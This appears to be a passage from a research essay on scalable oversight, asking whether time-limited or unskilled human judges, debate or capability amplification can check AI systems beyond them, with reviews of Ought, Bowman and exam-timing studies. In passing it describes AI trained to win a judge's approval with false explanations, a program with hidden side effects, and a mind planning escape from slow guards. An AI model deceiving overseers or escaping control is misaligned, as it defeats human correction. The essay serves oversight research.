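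Kosourikhina and Handley describe experiments which found that logical answers can be fast and belief-based answers slow. Psychologists' earlier explanation of the result with syllogisms, that beliefs produce quick answers and logic produces slow ones, now looks too simple. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that people give only slightly fewer analytical answers under time pressure or while doing a second mental task. Some psychologists conclude that people have an intuitive sense of logic, but Kosourikhina and Handley point to evidence that people react instead to surface features, such as whether the conclusion matches the wording of the premises. If they are right, a rushed judge could do well on simple arguments without having followed them.

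Other experiments found that haste makes people less accurate, but not always in the same way. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to judge how likely an event was, given its causes or effects. People's estimates were best with 20 seconds. But time pressure wasn't associated with every kind of error, and Kolvoort and colleagues concluded that a single mental mechanism was unlikely to cause them all. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people correctly sorted 72.7% of news headlines into true and false without time pressure and 69.6% with it, but they were no more inclined to call a headline true when rushed.

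In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, participants decided whether two faces belonged to the same person. With six or eight seconds they showed no overall preference for either answer, but with two or four seconds they leaned towards saying that the faces matched. If hurried judges leaned similarly towards accepting whatever an AI told them, a timed experiment would exaggerate how easily the AI could mislead a judge who wasn't in a hurry.

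A time limit can do harm even when it leaves people enough time. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* describes an experiment with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. Most participants could comfortably finish in 20 minutes, but people given a 20-minute limit were less accurate than people given no limit, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also less confident, which supports the idea that rushed people have some sense of how badly they are doing. By contrast, a week of uninterrupted reading might well make Oscar more confident without making him any more accurate.

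Many of these tasks take seconds, and none involves reading a long text with an AI system's help. They are good evidence that time pressure can distort judgement, but poor evidence of how much it distorts the judgement of someone who has five minutes to work with a story.

### Too easy and too hard at once

A time limit makes an oversight experiment too easy when success depends on the judge understanding the help they receive. Judges who have five minutes for a story still know what the characters want and what would answer the question. They recognise the decisive quotation when a debater shows it, and notice when the other debater changes the subject. If they have seen only two paragraphs, they know that the rest of the story might contradict what they read. A method can succeed with these judges by relying on abilities that an outclassed judge would lack. This is one way the new kinds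 of failure that Kenton and colleagues warned about could arise.

The same time limit makes the experiment too hard when success depends on patience. Someone overseeing a far more capable system might have a week for an important decision. They could check each step of an argument twice, ask for the same explanation in three different ways and sleep on the answer. Parrish and colleagues found that written debates didn't help judges who had 90 seconds or five minutes. Those judges understood the stories well enough but may not have had time to compare the arguments, so the result doesn't show that debate would be useless to a judge with more time.

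We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, and their sizes depend on the method. Suppose one method shows the judge a decisive piece of evidence, and another breaks an argument into fifty steps that anyone can check. With a five-minute limit, the first will probably do better, because judges can recognise the evidence but can't get through fifty steps. If the judge has a week but lacks the relevant concepts, the second could easily do better.

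## Can enough time, or enough people, make up for a missing concept?

Someone who spends a week on a report and still misses the point might also miss it after a thousand years. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running a million times faster than normal. It would get through a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours, but it would think only about the things dogs think about. He plainly doubted that this would ever produce a human insight.

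Vinge criticised the habit of imagining superintelligence as a human mind at high speed, though he agreed that even such a mind would be dangerous. If you were locked in a house and your guards thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have years to plan an escape. But guards who found your plan on paper could follow it, given time to read. If the plan depended on ideas as far beyond them as arithmetic is beyond a dog, finding it might not help them.

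The comparison with dogs applies to human overseers only if people can lack something as basic as whatever dogs lack. Vinge didn't prove that this is possible, and the physicist David Deutsch denies it.

### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a reply quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, Deutsch says that computers can make up for our brains' lack of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees meant a limit that no amount of speed or memory would overcome, Deutsch thinks he was claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is much like believing in the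 supernatural.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch repeats the argument about speed and memory. He says a brain can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If some concept required a special piece of brain that humans don't have, that piece would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that produced the same signals and chemicals would do the same job, so a person fitted with it could understand the concept.

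Deutsch wouldn't expect extra thinking time to help Vinge's dog. He told Patel that animals' sophisticated behaviour comes from knowledge in their genes, and that they can't create explanations. He thinks humans gained that ability in a single jump, and that there is no higher level for an AI to reach. He and Vinge could therefore agree about the dog but disagree about whether people could ever be in its position.

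His argument against Rees is too quick, though. Dogs can't understand electrons, but electrons aren't supernatural. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans are in a similar position with consciousness and free will, which he believes have natural explanations that human minds can't reach (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). Deutsch could reply that dogs can't explain anything at all, so they tell us nothing about the limits of minds that can. But that reply depends on the single jump, which Deutsch only tentatively assumed because he knew of no plausible argument against it.

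It is also hard to say who has made the jump. *Why do people think humans are stupid*, another online discussion, includes the claim that a motivated, intelligent person could grasp anything given enough time. One commenter asks in reply whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and why it should start being true at any particular score. Patel similarly asked Deutsch whether the 21% to 24% of Americans who had scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey could explain quantum computing. People at that level struggled with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence.

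Deutsch said they could learn to. He thinks that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and want to learn. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would first have to absorb much of another culture. Patel was unconvinced, and pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch answered that the twin studies might have missed some other cause, such as a trait that unconsciously affects how adults treat a child.

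Even if Deutsch is right, his view helps an overseer less than it seems to. He mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain that could learn it, but who will never want to enough to put in the work. A judge who would need thirty years of study to understand an AI system's argument is in much the same position. Deutsch claims that the ceiling on a person's accuracy curve is never permanently fixed, but he doesn't claim that anyone could raise it far enough in a working life. The brain device that would speed up learning doesn't exist.

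### Carrying out a program without understanding it

Deutsch's argument relies on the mathematical fact that a very simple machine, called a Turing machine, can carry out any computation. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape, following a table of rules. Bostrom noted that a person with enough time and paper could do the same, and could even carry out the program of the most advanced AI system by hand.

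People can carry out a computation without understanding it. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* wrote that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably work out a particular value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the answer is unimaginably large. Doing so would have little to do with understanding the answer. Another participant gave the example of a child in kindergarten, who can learn to manipulate the symbols of simple logic and so could perform every operation in a computation about semiconductors. But the child would have no idea what any of it was for, and might not notice if part of it went missing.

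Carrying out an AI system's steps is not enough to oversee it. Suppose the system declares a bridge design safe, and a clerk called Greta spends several lifetimes working through its program by hand. If she makes no mistakes, she will reach the same verdict, and we will have learned nothing new about the bridge. If developers accidentally trained the system to approve bridges that look safe to inspectors, Greta will approve them too.

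Greta would be more useful if she worked through a different program that engineers had written to check bridge designs. She could then catch a mistake by blindly following rules, just as someone can use long multiplication to catch a false claim about the factors of a number. But someone else would have to understand bridge design well enough to know that the program checks the right things.

A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion objected that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. That seems fair, since Deutsch writes about computers as aids to people who explain things. But, as another participant replied, without equating the two we lose the strongest reason to believe that people can understand everything. Mathematicians have proved that simple machines can run any program, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanations.

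### Theories that work but that nobody can picture

Understanding can also be partial. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish between having an accurate theory and grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges a tesseract (a four-dimensional cube) has, but probably none of them can picture one. Physicists can calculate how mass curves space and time well enough for satellite navigation to work, but they can't imagine that curvature as easily as a falling apple.

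A judge with a theory of this sort could check claims without picturing what they describe. If an AI system claimed that a tesseract had 30 edges, a mathematician could calculate the correct number, 32. This becomes difficult when there are too many claims to calculate. Boudry and colleagues write that people new to quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully even to get trivial results, but as they become experts, they often sense that a conclusion is wrong before doing the calculation and know roughly what answer to expect. An overseer with thousands of pages to judge would need something like the expert's sense of where to look.

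A judge may also accept a false theory because it is easier to understand. Vlerick and Boudry point out that a person can fully understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, although it is false. If the true explanation of a result were impossible to grasp and a false one were easy, a judge who relied on the feeling of understanding would choose the false one. Training an AI system to win the judge's approval would then reward it for giving the false explanation.

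Boudry and colleagues are optimistic that people can acquire new concepts. They imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space or quantum physics. The aliens would have been wrong. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but people invented writing and mathematics, explained unfamiliar things by comparing them with familiar ones, and built on each other's work. Boudry and colleagues expect progress to slow gradually near any limits rather than stop abruptly.

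This is good evidence against confident claims that some idea will always be out of reach, but it is less reassuring for an overseer who has to decide something next year. If understanding the idea takes longer than a working life, the judge has a gap in kind by the earlier definition, even if humanity eventually understands it.

Boudry and colleagues place most of their hope in many people working together. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, but the scientists understand it collectively. If many people can jointly understand what none of them understands alone, a large enough group of ordinary judges might be able to oversee a system beyond any one of them.

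### A day at a time

Whether more people can make up for a missing concept depends on how they divide their time. Joel, who knew no engineering, needed a 300-hour course before he could judge engineering reports with 85% accuracy. Thirty-eight people like Joel, working one eight-hour day each, would have slightly more than 300 hours between them, but if each started the course from the beginning, none would finish even 3% of it. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson had each studied for years before they pooled what they knew.

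Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, also proposed capability amplification, which needs a group of workers who each have little time to do better than this. Developers train an AI system to imitate a person who works for a short time. Many copies of the system work together on a question that none could answer alone. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats. The time limit here is a practical need rather than a stand-in for something else, because training requires a great many examples of a person at work, and nobody could collect enough if each example lasted a month.

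*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the 2018 objections of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's main example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the enormous full table of numbers describing that change. He asked how any number of workers could invent this method if each knew arithmetic, could learn algebra by the end of their first day, and then stopped for ever.

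Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. People can think of a second derivative, the rate at which a slope changes, as acceleration. He doubted that a similar comparison existed here, and even if one did, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The workers could succeed by operating a Turing machine that ran a more intelligent program. Yudkowsky wrote that each worker would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. The program would do the thinking, and the workers' good intentions would not affect it. He compared them to the man in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who speaks only English but sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The replies may be in excellent Chinese, but if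 the messages are about what to order in a restaurant, the man can't ask for the dish he likes.

Letting the workers disobey wouldn't solve this. Yudkowsky imagined good people who could write a different symbol whenever they thought it right. They still couldn't steer the program, because they wouldn't know whether it was using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil.

It helps to see how far such workers could get with a simpler piece of calculus. Between the points x and x + h, the curve y = x² has an average slope of

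((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h.

Someone on their first day of algebra can check this. The next person can notice that when h is tiny the slope is almost exactly 2x, another can give this quantity a name, and later workers can use the name without repeating the steps. So a chain of beginners can build part of calculus in pieces that each of them can check. But someone has to think of asking about two points very close together, and someone has to see that slopes would be useful for training a neural network. Both are hard for a person who has seen only one of the pieces.

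Christiano largely agreed about the difficulties but thought them less serious. He accepted that his method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he didn't see this as a strong objection. He expected people, even those with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face. This claim is more modest than Deutsch's because it requires people to be able to answer the important questions, but not to understand everything.

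Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He was much less sure about people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day, and wondered whether they would ever invent fire or the wheel. Much of their dispute was therefore about whether understanding can build up when nobody lives long enough to hold it.

Testing a system's results while ignoring how it reached them may not solve the problem, because the tests can miss side effects. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that it works by running it, but it might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, and running it on a thousand cubes wouldn't reveal that. The overseer wants a program that solves cubes and does nothing else, which is much harder to test. Christiano proposed having a more capable overseer, itself built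 by amplification, look inside the weaker system that wrote the program. He called this a hard problem, and his proposal works only if amplification can produce that overseer.

In the end, Christiano thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into parts. He hoped they could find simple tasks on which they expected different results, and try them. He didn't propose trying to invent Hessian-free optimisation itself, because in 2018 inventing new algorithms was far beyond what machine learning could do.

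### Ten minutes each

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris, who had been reading Christiano's work, described an early test of this kind, a game called relay programming. A team receives a difficult puzzle, and each player works on it for ten minutes before sending notes to the next, who has never seen it. Shlegeris was 75% confident that in five hours he could solve, alone, a puzzle about rearranging the digits of cube numbers, but he didn't expect to make much progress on it in ten minutes.

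This was a proposal with no results, but Shlegeris guessed that he could build the visible parts of a simple app in ten-minute pieces in less than twice the usual time. He doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into good French this way without translation software. The copies would have plenty of time between them, but none would know enough French. He admitted that the example was a little unfair, because the translation would take him a long time even without the ten-minute limit.

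Ought, a research organisation studying whether people could solve hard problems piece by piece, ran the game from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four.

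The organisers expected one of these players, working alone, to need between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. Players spent an average of about 70 minutes in total on each puzzle, so many puzzles got as much time as a single person might have needed. That suggests dividing the work made it much less efficient. But the turns were spread unevenly, only 25 puzzles had at least five turns, and nobody gave the same puzzles to people working alone.

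The failures also had ordinary causes. On one puzzle, 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. On another, the final answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. One player sometimes needed the whole ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes. The same player made good progress when the task in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

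Ought warned that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time, which makes it hard to blame the failures on dividing the work. Players also needed several turns to learn to prepare the work for the next person instead of trying to solve as much as possible. And because they were mostly strangers, they couldn't be confident that earlier players' work was free of mistakes.

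In separate experiments, Ought had people divide questions into a tree of smaller questions. Seven to ten participants, from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI, met online for an hour at a time and mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most of the seven sessions, they had 90 seconds for each smaller question. A question that took one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or roughly twelve times as long.

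The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that dividing up thought was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic. It planned to rely more on limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters per piece, because this would force them to divide the work without rushing them.

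None of this tested Yudkowsky's example very closely. Any of the participants could presumably have read and understood an SAT passage within ten minutes, so the experiment divided a time gap into smaller ones. The programming puzzles came a little closer, since some players may have lacked the necessary mathematics, but Ought hadn't measured what mathematics each player knew.

Ought did show that groups could carry out any computation. Its engineer Derek Elkins set up a question-answering system to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express every possible program. After someone worked through two small expressions by hand, the system could reuse those steps to evaluate any other expression automatically. But Yudkowsky had never doubted that people could run programs this way, only that they would understand the programs they ran.

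A small group's failure wouldn't settle the question either. Christiano's proposal involves vast numbers of workers, helped by AI systems that have learned from earlier rounds, and ten volunteers with a shared document have neither advantage. Amplification could work even if ten people couldn't solve the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them had read. A success would be much more informative, provided the researchers had first checked that each person lacked the concept and couldn't learn it in a single turn. They would also have to check whether the participants could tell a right answer from a wrong one, because a group that had merely followed instructions might not be able to.

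### Chains of machines

Language models make larger experiments possible, because a researcher can run thousands of short turns cheaply. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million pieces. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempted the whole puzzle alone failed with more than about six disks.

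Meyerson and colleagues had each model choose only one move. Several answers competed at every step until one was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right move wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a single model would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves or so. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of a mistake at any step to about one in 96 million. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is then about 99%, and relatively small models were good enough for this method.

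So a very large group of limited workers can be extremely reliable. But Meyerson and colleagues had defined the steps beforehand, and they describe how to divide a task well as a separate, open question. By the same formula, if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the group's chance to about 16%. The physics students who saw the word "energy" and missed that a problem was about momentum might be such voters, in which case asking more of them would make a wrong answer more likely.

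For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules and gave the models no steps to follow. In one game, the player has to set two dials to match a pair of lamps, press one button, make one more move and then press another button in time, but the screen explains none of this. Each attempt, or life, starts from a different position, so copying earlier moves doesn't help and the player has to work out the rules.

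Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed on a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models Liu tried, the chain learned less. After eight lives it had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

To find out why, Liu changed what each agent could see.

| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can see | Result |
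|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its own full history | No note | The standard for comparison |
| Chain with full records | The record of every earlier life | No note needed | As good as one agent |
| Chain with notes written from the records | 300 characters | The record of every earlier life | Recovers 70% to 82% of the loss, in the games where it was largest |
| Ordinary chain | 300 characters | The previous note and one life | About half as fast as one agent |

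Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one; replacing the agent did no harm in itself. A rule that could be seen only across several lives disappeared, because no agent saw enough lives to notice it. When the writers could read all the records, their notes contained about twice as many of the true rules (47% against 24% for one model). Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

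These results give both Yudkowsky and Christiano some support. Christiano can point out that no agent had to live through all eight lives, since a newcomer who read the full record did just as well. Somebody did have to see the whole record at once, though, which supports Yudkowsky. Reading the whole record is easy for a game, but the record of a long scientific project might take more than a day to read.

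People may lose less than models do when they work in a chain. Liu based the design on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues. In each chain, eight people took turns at a video game that was new to them. Each person had two lives, then wrote advice for the next. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the games were simple enough for one person to learn, so the experiment couldn't show whether a chain can reach an idea that none of its members could reach alone.

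Liu's hardest games are more relevant to that question. The chain did worst, compared with the single agent, in games that a model could learn only after several lives. Dividing the work did no harm in games that a model couldn't learn at all, because one agent with eight lives and a perfect memory made no progress either. More capable models had the same trouble with harder games. Yet even the weakest model could use rules it had almost no chance of discovering. It reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without help, and in 95.8% with a correct note of 300 characters or fewer.

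## Does extra time close a gap in knowledge as it closes a gap in reading?

Bowman and colleagues gave the same AI assistant to people who lacked knowledge and to people who lacked time. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. They had no time limit, but many of the questions required specialist knowledge. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from QuALITY. Participants in both groups answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without any help.

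| | Exam questions, no time limit | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people, unaided, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
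| Reference score | 90.0% (estimate for experts) | 93.5% (readers with no time limit) |

Votes from more confident people counted more. The assistant was a 2022 model, so its own scores are now only of historical interest, but the experiment still shows how much each group benefited from help.

To compare the groups, we can divide the improvement by the gap between the unaided score and the reference score. For individuals, help closed (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 55% of the gap on the exam questions and (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 63% on the stories. For the votes, it closed 50% on the exam questions and 83% on the stories.

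Help therefore seems to have closed more of the time gap than of the knowledge gap, but the evidence is weak. The 90% for experts is a guess in the MMLU paper about how a committee of specialists would do. If the true figure were 86%, help would have closed 63% of each gap for individuals. The results also come from only four people per task, and the two groups answered different questions. With 100 questions in each condition, the standard error, which measures how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to another, is roughly 20 percentage points for the 50% figure and 8 for the 83% figure. Chance could therefore explain the difference between the two figures.

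Voting also affected the two groups differently. Without the assistant, it raised the exam-takers' score by almost nine points and the readers' by less than two. This may be because people know different things, so one person who remembers some law can outvote three who are guessing, while four people who have each skimmed a story have little to offer one another. With the assistant, voting added less than three points for the exam-takers and nine for the readers. The exam-takers may have shared the assistant's mistakes, since they all had to rely on it for facts.

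### What the exam-takers couldn't check

The readers could check the assistant's answers against the story. One said the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then ask for a quotation containing the answer. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive, such as a radium gun, that the reader could search for. Another reader asked whether the hero of a space adventure ever got mugged. The assistant said yes, then described a space battle and a crash landing with no mugging in it. Even someone who hadn't read the story could see that this didn't support the answer.

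This worked less well for questions of interpretation. The readers found that the assistant often made things up when they asked about a story's message, and a single quotation can rarely settle such questions.

The exam-takers had no text to search, so they tested whether the assistant was consistent. They restarted the conversation about twice per question and sometimes asked about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question. The readers rarely restarted, probably because they had no time. The exam-takers also learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

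Some participants asked for definitions before they asked for an answer. One question was about the legal name for a deed's restriction on how later owners could divide a piece of land. The participant asked the assistant what each of the four options meant. The assistant explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, which matched the deed and was the right answer. A few sentences supplied the knowledge the participant lacked, and the participant could apply it without a law degree.

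But the participant had to trust the definitions. An assistant that had learned a false definition might repeat it after every restart, so a consistency test would not expose the mistake. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

The participants' confidence shows the same problem. Without help, the exam-takers were 54% confident on average and right 57% of the time. With help, they were 80% confident and right 75% of the time. The readers were very underconfident without help, at 38% confidence and 49% accuracy, but with help their confidence nearly matched their accuracy, at 75% and 77%. Calibration error, the average difference between people's stated confidence and how often they are right, doubled from 6 to 12 points for the exam-takers and fell from 17 to 7 for the readers.

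An overseer with no answer key has to decide when to trust their own judgement, so this difference may matter more than the difference in accuracy. The exam-takers' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of their 100 questions, but was right on only 81% of those. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which strategies worked, which an overseer of a superhuman system couldn't do.

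### A trivia expert and a speed-reader

Each group originally had five members. Bowman and colleagues left out one exam-taker who scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%, and one reader who scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both did better than the assistant, so neither had the gap the experiment was meant to study. The researchers couldn't completely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

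Finishing a 5,000-word story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the usual pace. If the speed-reader managed this, the time limit wasn't a handicap for them. The other readers could have got the same benefit by reading at their own pace for half an hour. The trivia expert's advantage presumably came from years of learning, so the other exam-takers couldn't have got it by thinking about the questions for longer.

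Both of these people came close to the reference scores without help from an AI system, so each gap was one of degree. Excluding them was reasonable for an experiment about people who need help, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

### Half an hour with the internet

The exam-takers couldn't look anything up when they worked alone, so they might have closed their gap with a search engine and some patience. David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of questions that later debate experiments have also used, to make this very difficult. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists who tried to make the answers hard to find online. According to Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes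 per question on average, with unrestricted use of the web, and scored 34%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% leaving out questions where they later spotted a mistake. (GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and newer models have left that figure far behind.)

Someone who guesses blindly will score 25%. With half an hour and the internet, the non-experts scored only about nine points more than that, as if they had found the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest. The experts' 65% is what people would be expected to score if they found the answers to 53% and guessed the rest. Half an hour is enough for an ordinary reader to read a whole QuALITY story, and when three such readers vote, they are nearly always right.

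Suppose a question asks what a molecule will turn into after four successive reactions. A non-expert can look up each reaction in a minute or two. But the molecule on the web page won't be the one in the question, so they must recognise which part of the new molecule will react and whether another part will interfere. A chemist learns to do this by working through hundreds of examples. The covenant question, by contrast, needed only a definition, and half an hour with a search engine would probably have been plenty.

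GPQA shows that some knowledge gaps survive half an hour of searching, but it can't show how common they are, because its writers were looking for questions that would expose them. GPQA Diamond, the hardest and best-known part of the test, would exaggerate the gap further, because it contains only the 198 questions that both experts who tried them got right and most non-experts got wrong. A non-expert who took a chemistry degree could presumably answer many of the chemistry questions, so people can still close this gap by studying.

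### Extra time in exams

Exam designers have studied extra time for decades because they need to know whether students with low scores are slow or don't know the material. Most exams measure both speed and knowledge. By one traditional rule, a test counts as unspeeded if nearly everyone answers three quarters of the questions and 80% reach the last one. But students may reach the last question only by rushing, so a better way to find out whether the time limit affects scores is to give some students more time and see who improves.

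For *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005) gave 1,929 students a practice version of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. They randomly assigned the students to standard time, time and a half, or double time, and grouped them by their scores on an earlier test. Among students without learning disabilities, the middle group scored about 43 points higher in maths with time and a half, on the exam's scale of 200 to 800. The lowest group gained nothing, averaging a raw score of 15.2 in standard time and 14.9 with time and a half. With double time, the lowest group averaged 17.1, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

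Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003), in *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, got a similar result by removing questions instead of adding minutes. Cutting a 30-minute verbal section from 35 questions to 23 gave students 78 seconds per question instead of 51. The extra time added less than 10 points to verbal scores and less than 30 to maths scores, and it didn't help students who scored 400 or lower. Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes a similar analysis by Wainer and colleagues, in which the highest-scoring students gained the most from extra time in maths, almost 35 points.

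Mandinach and colleagues thought that extra time couldn't help students who had no effective way of solving the problems. They made the same point about language tests. A student who doesn't know a word will probably still not know it ten minutes later, but a student who ran out of time before reaching a passage can use the extra time to read it. In *Extra time in assessments*, a review of 37 studies for the English exam regulator, Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025) agree that extra time can make up for working slowly but not for missing knowledge. In one of those studies, more time brought minor gains in vocabulary and larger gains in reading comprehension.

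Another study in the review found both gaps in the same children. Children with learning disabilities gained more from extra time than other children did on maths problems that required a lot of reading and writing, but less on calculations and mathematical concepts. The researchers argued that these children read and wrote too slowly to finish the wordy problems, but didn't know enough to answer some of the other questions however long they had.

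The adults in Lesaux, Pearson and Siegel's *The effects of timed and untimed testing conditions* come closer to lacking only time. Sixty-four people took two versions of a reading test, one limited to 20 minutes and one that let them work at their own pace for up to 40. The 22 with reading disabilities all benefited from the extra time, while the other readers did about as well with either limit. With the longer limit, the 13 people with milder disabilities no longer scored significantly below average readers. Their vocabulary wasn't significantly worse either, so they seem to have had most of the knowledge they needed but not enough time to use it. With such a small group, though, the study could have missed a modest difference.

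There are exceptions. In Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline's *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (2003), almost 16,000 people took part of an American exam for entry to graduate school, some with 50% more time. The extra time added about seven points to both verbal and maths scores, again on a scale of 200 to 800, and weaker candidates gained slightly more in maths. These candidates may have known the maths but worked slowly, since even weaker applicants to graduate school have usually been through university. Cuff and colleagues warn that the effects vary with the test and the students. Some people gain little because they find it hard to use extra time well, so a score that doesn't rise with extra time doesn't prove that someone lacks the knowledge.

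Within a single sitting, extra time mostly helps people who already have the knowledge to use it. All of these studies added at most a few hours, so they don't show what the weakest students could have learned in a year.

Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* that slow students do as well as fast ones, on average, if everyone has enough time to finish. They want medical exams to give all candidates the maximum extra time now available to disabled candidates, typically double, because they think a time limit spoils a test of knowledge by making the score depend partly on speed. Oversight researchers who give a judge five minutes with a story deliberately impose the kind of limit that Weiner and colleagues oppose. The judge's low score shows mainly that five minutes is too short, and is weak evidence of how the judge would cope with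 material they couldn't understand.

### One minute or two

A little more time may make no difference, even to a judge who lacks only time. Before their main experiment on written debates, Parrish and colleagues tried three time limits on a smaller group of judges, who had to choose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story. The first limit was 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments that quickly, so the researchers raised it to 90 seconds and then, for half of the questions in the last round, to 120. Accuracy barely changed and, if anything, was slightly lower with 120 seconds than with 90.

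Two minutes may have been too short to change how the judges worked. Someone who needs 15 to 30 minutes to read a story can get through 3% to 7% of it in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. With either limit, it makes sense to search for a likely word and read the sentences around it. Parrish and colleagues suggested that people might have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60, but said they would then have expected the results to vary more between judges.

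Many judges may not have wanted the extra time, either. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, the typical judge finished in about a minute. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a right answer, so moving on from a doubtful question might have earned them more than lingering over it. Judges with longer average times were no more accurate.

A time limit can also affect people by making them feel rushed. Weiner and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups of doctors in training had the same amount of time to diagnose the same kinds of cases, but one group saw signals suggesting they were behind schedule. That group made 37% more errors. Two judges who each have five minutes could therefore perform differently if one feels more rushed than the other.

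For a long story, accuracy may rise quickly while the judge searches for keywords, stay almost flat for several minutes, and rise again once there is time to read properly. The smooth exponential curve that fitted Ida's scores would describe this poorly. The flat part might extend to five minutes. With 90 seconds, two options and no help beyond the story, Parrish and colleagues' judges were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. That is equivalent to finding the answer to between 25% and 40% of the questions and guessing the rest. Bowman and colleagues' unaided readers had five minutes and four options, and the same correction for guessing gives 31%. The questions and the people were different, so this is only a hint.

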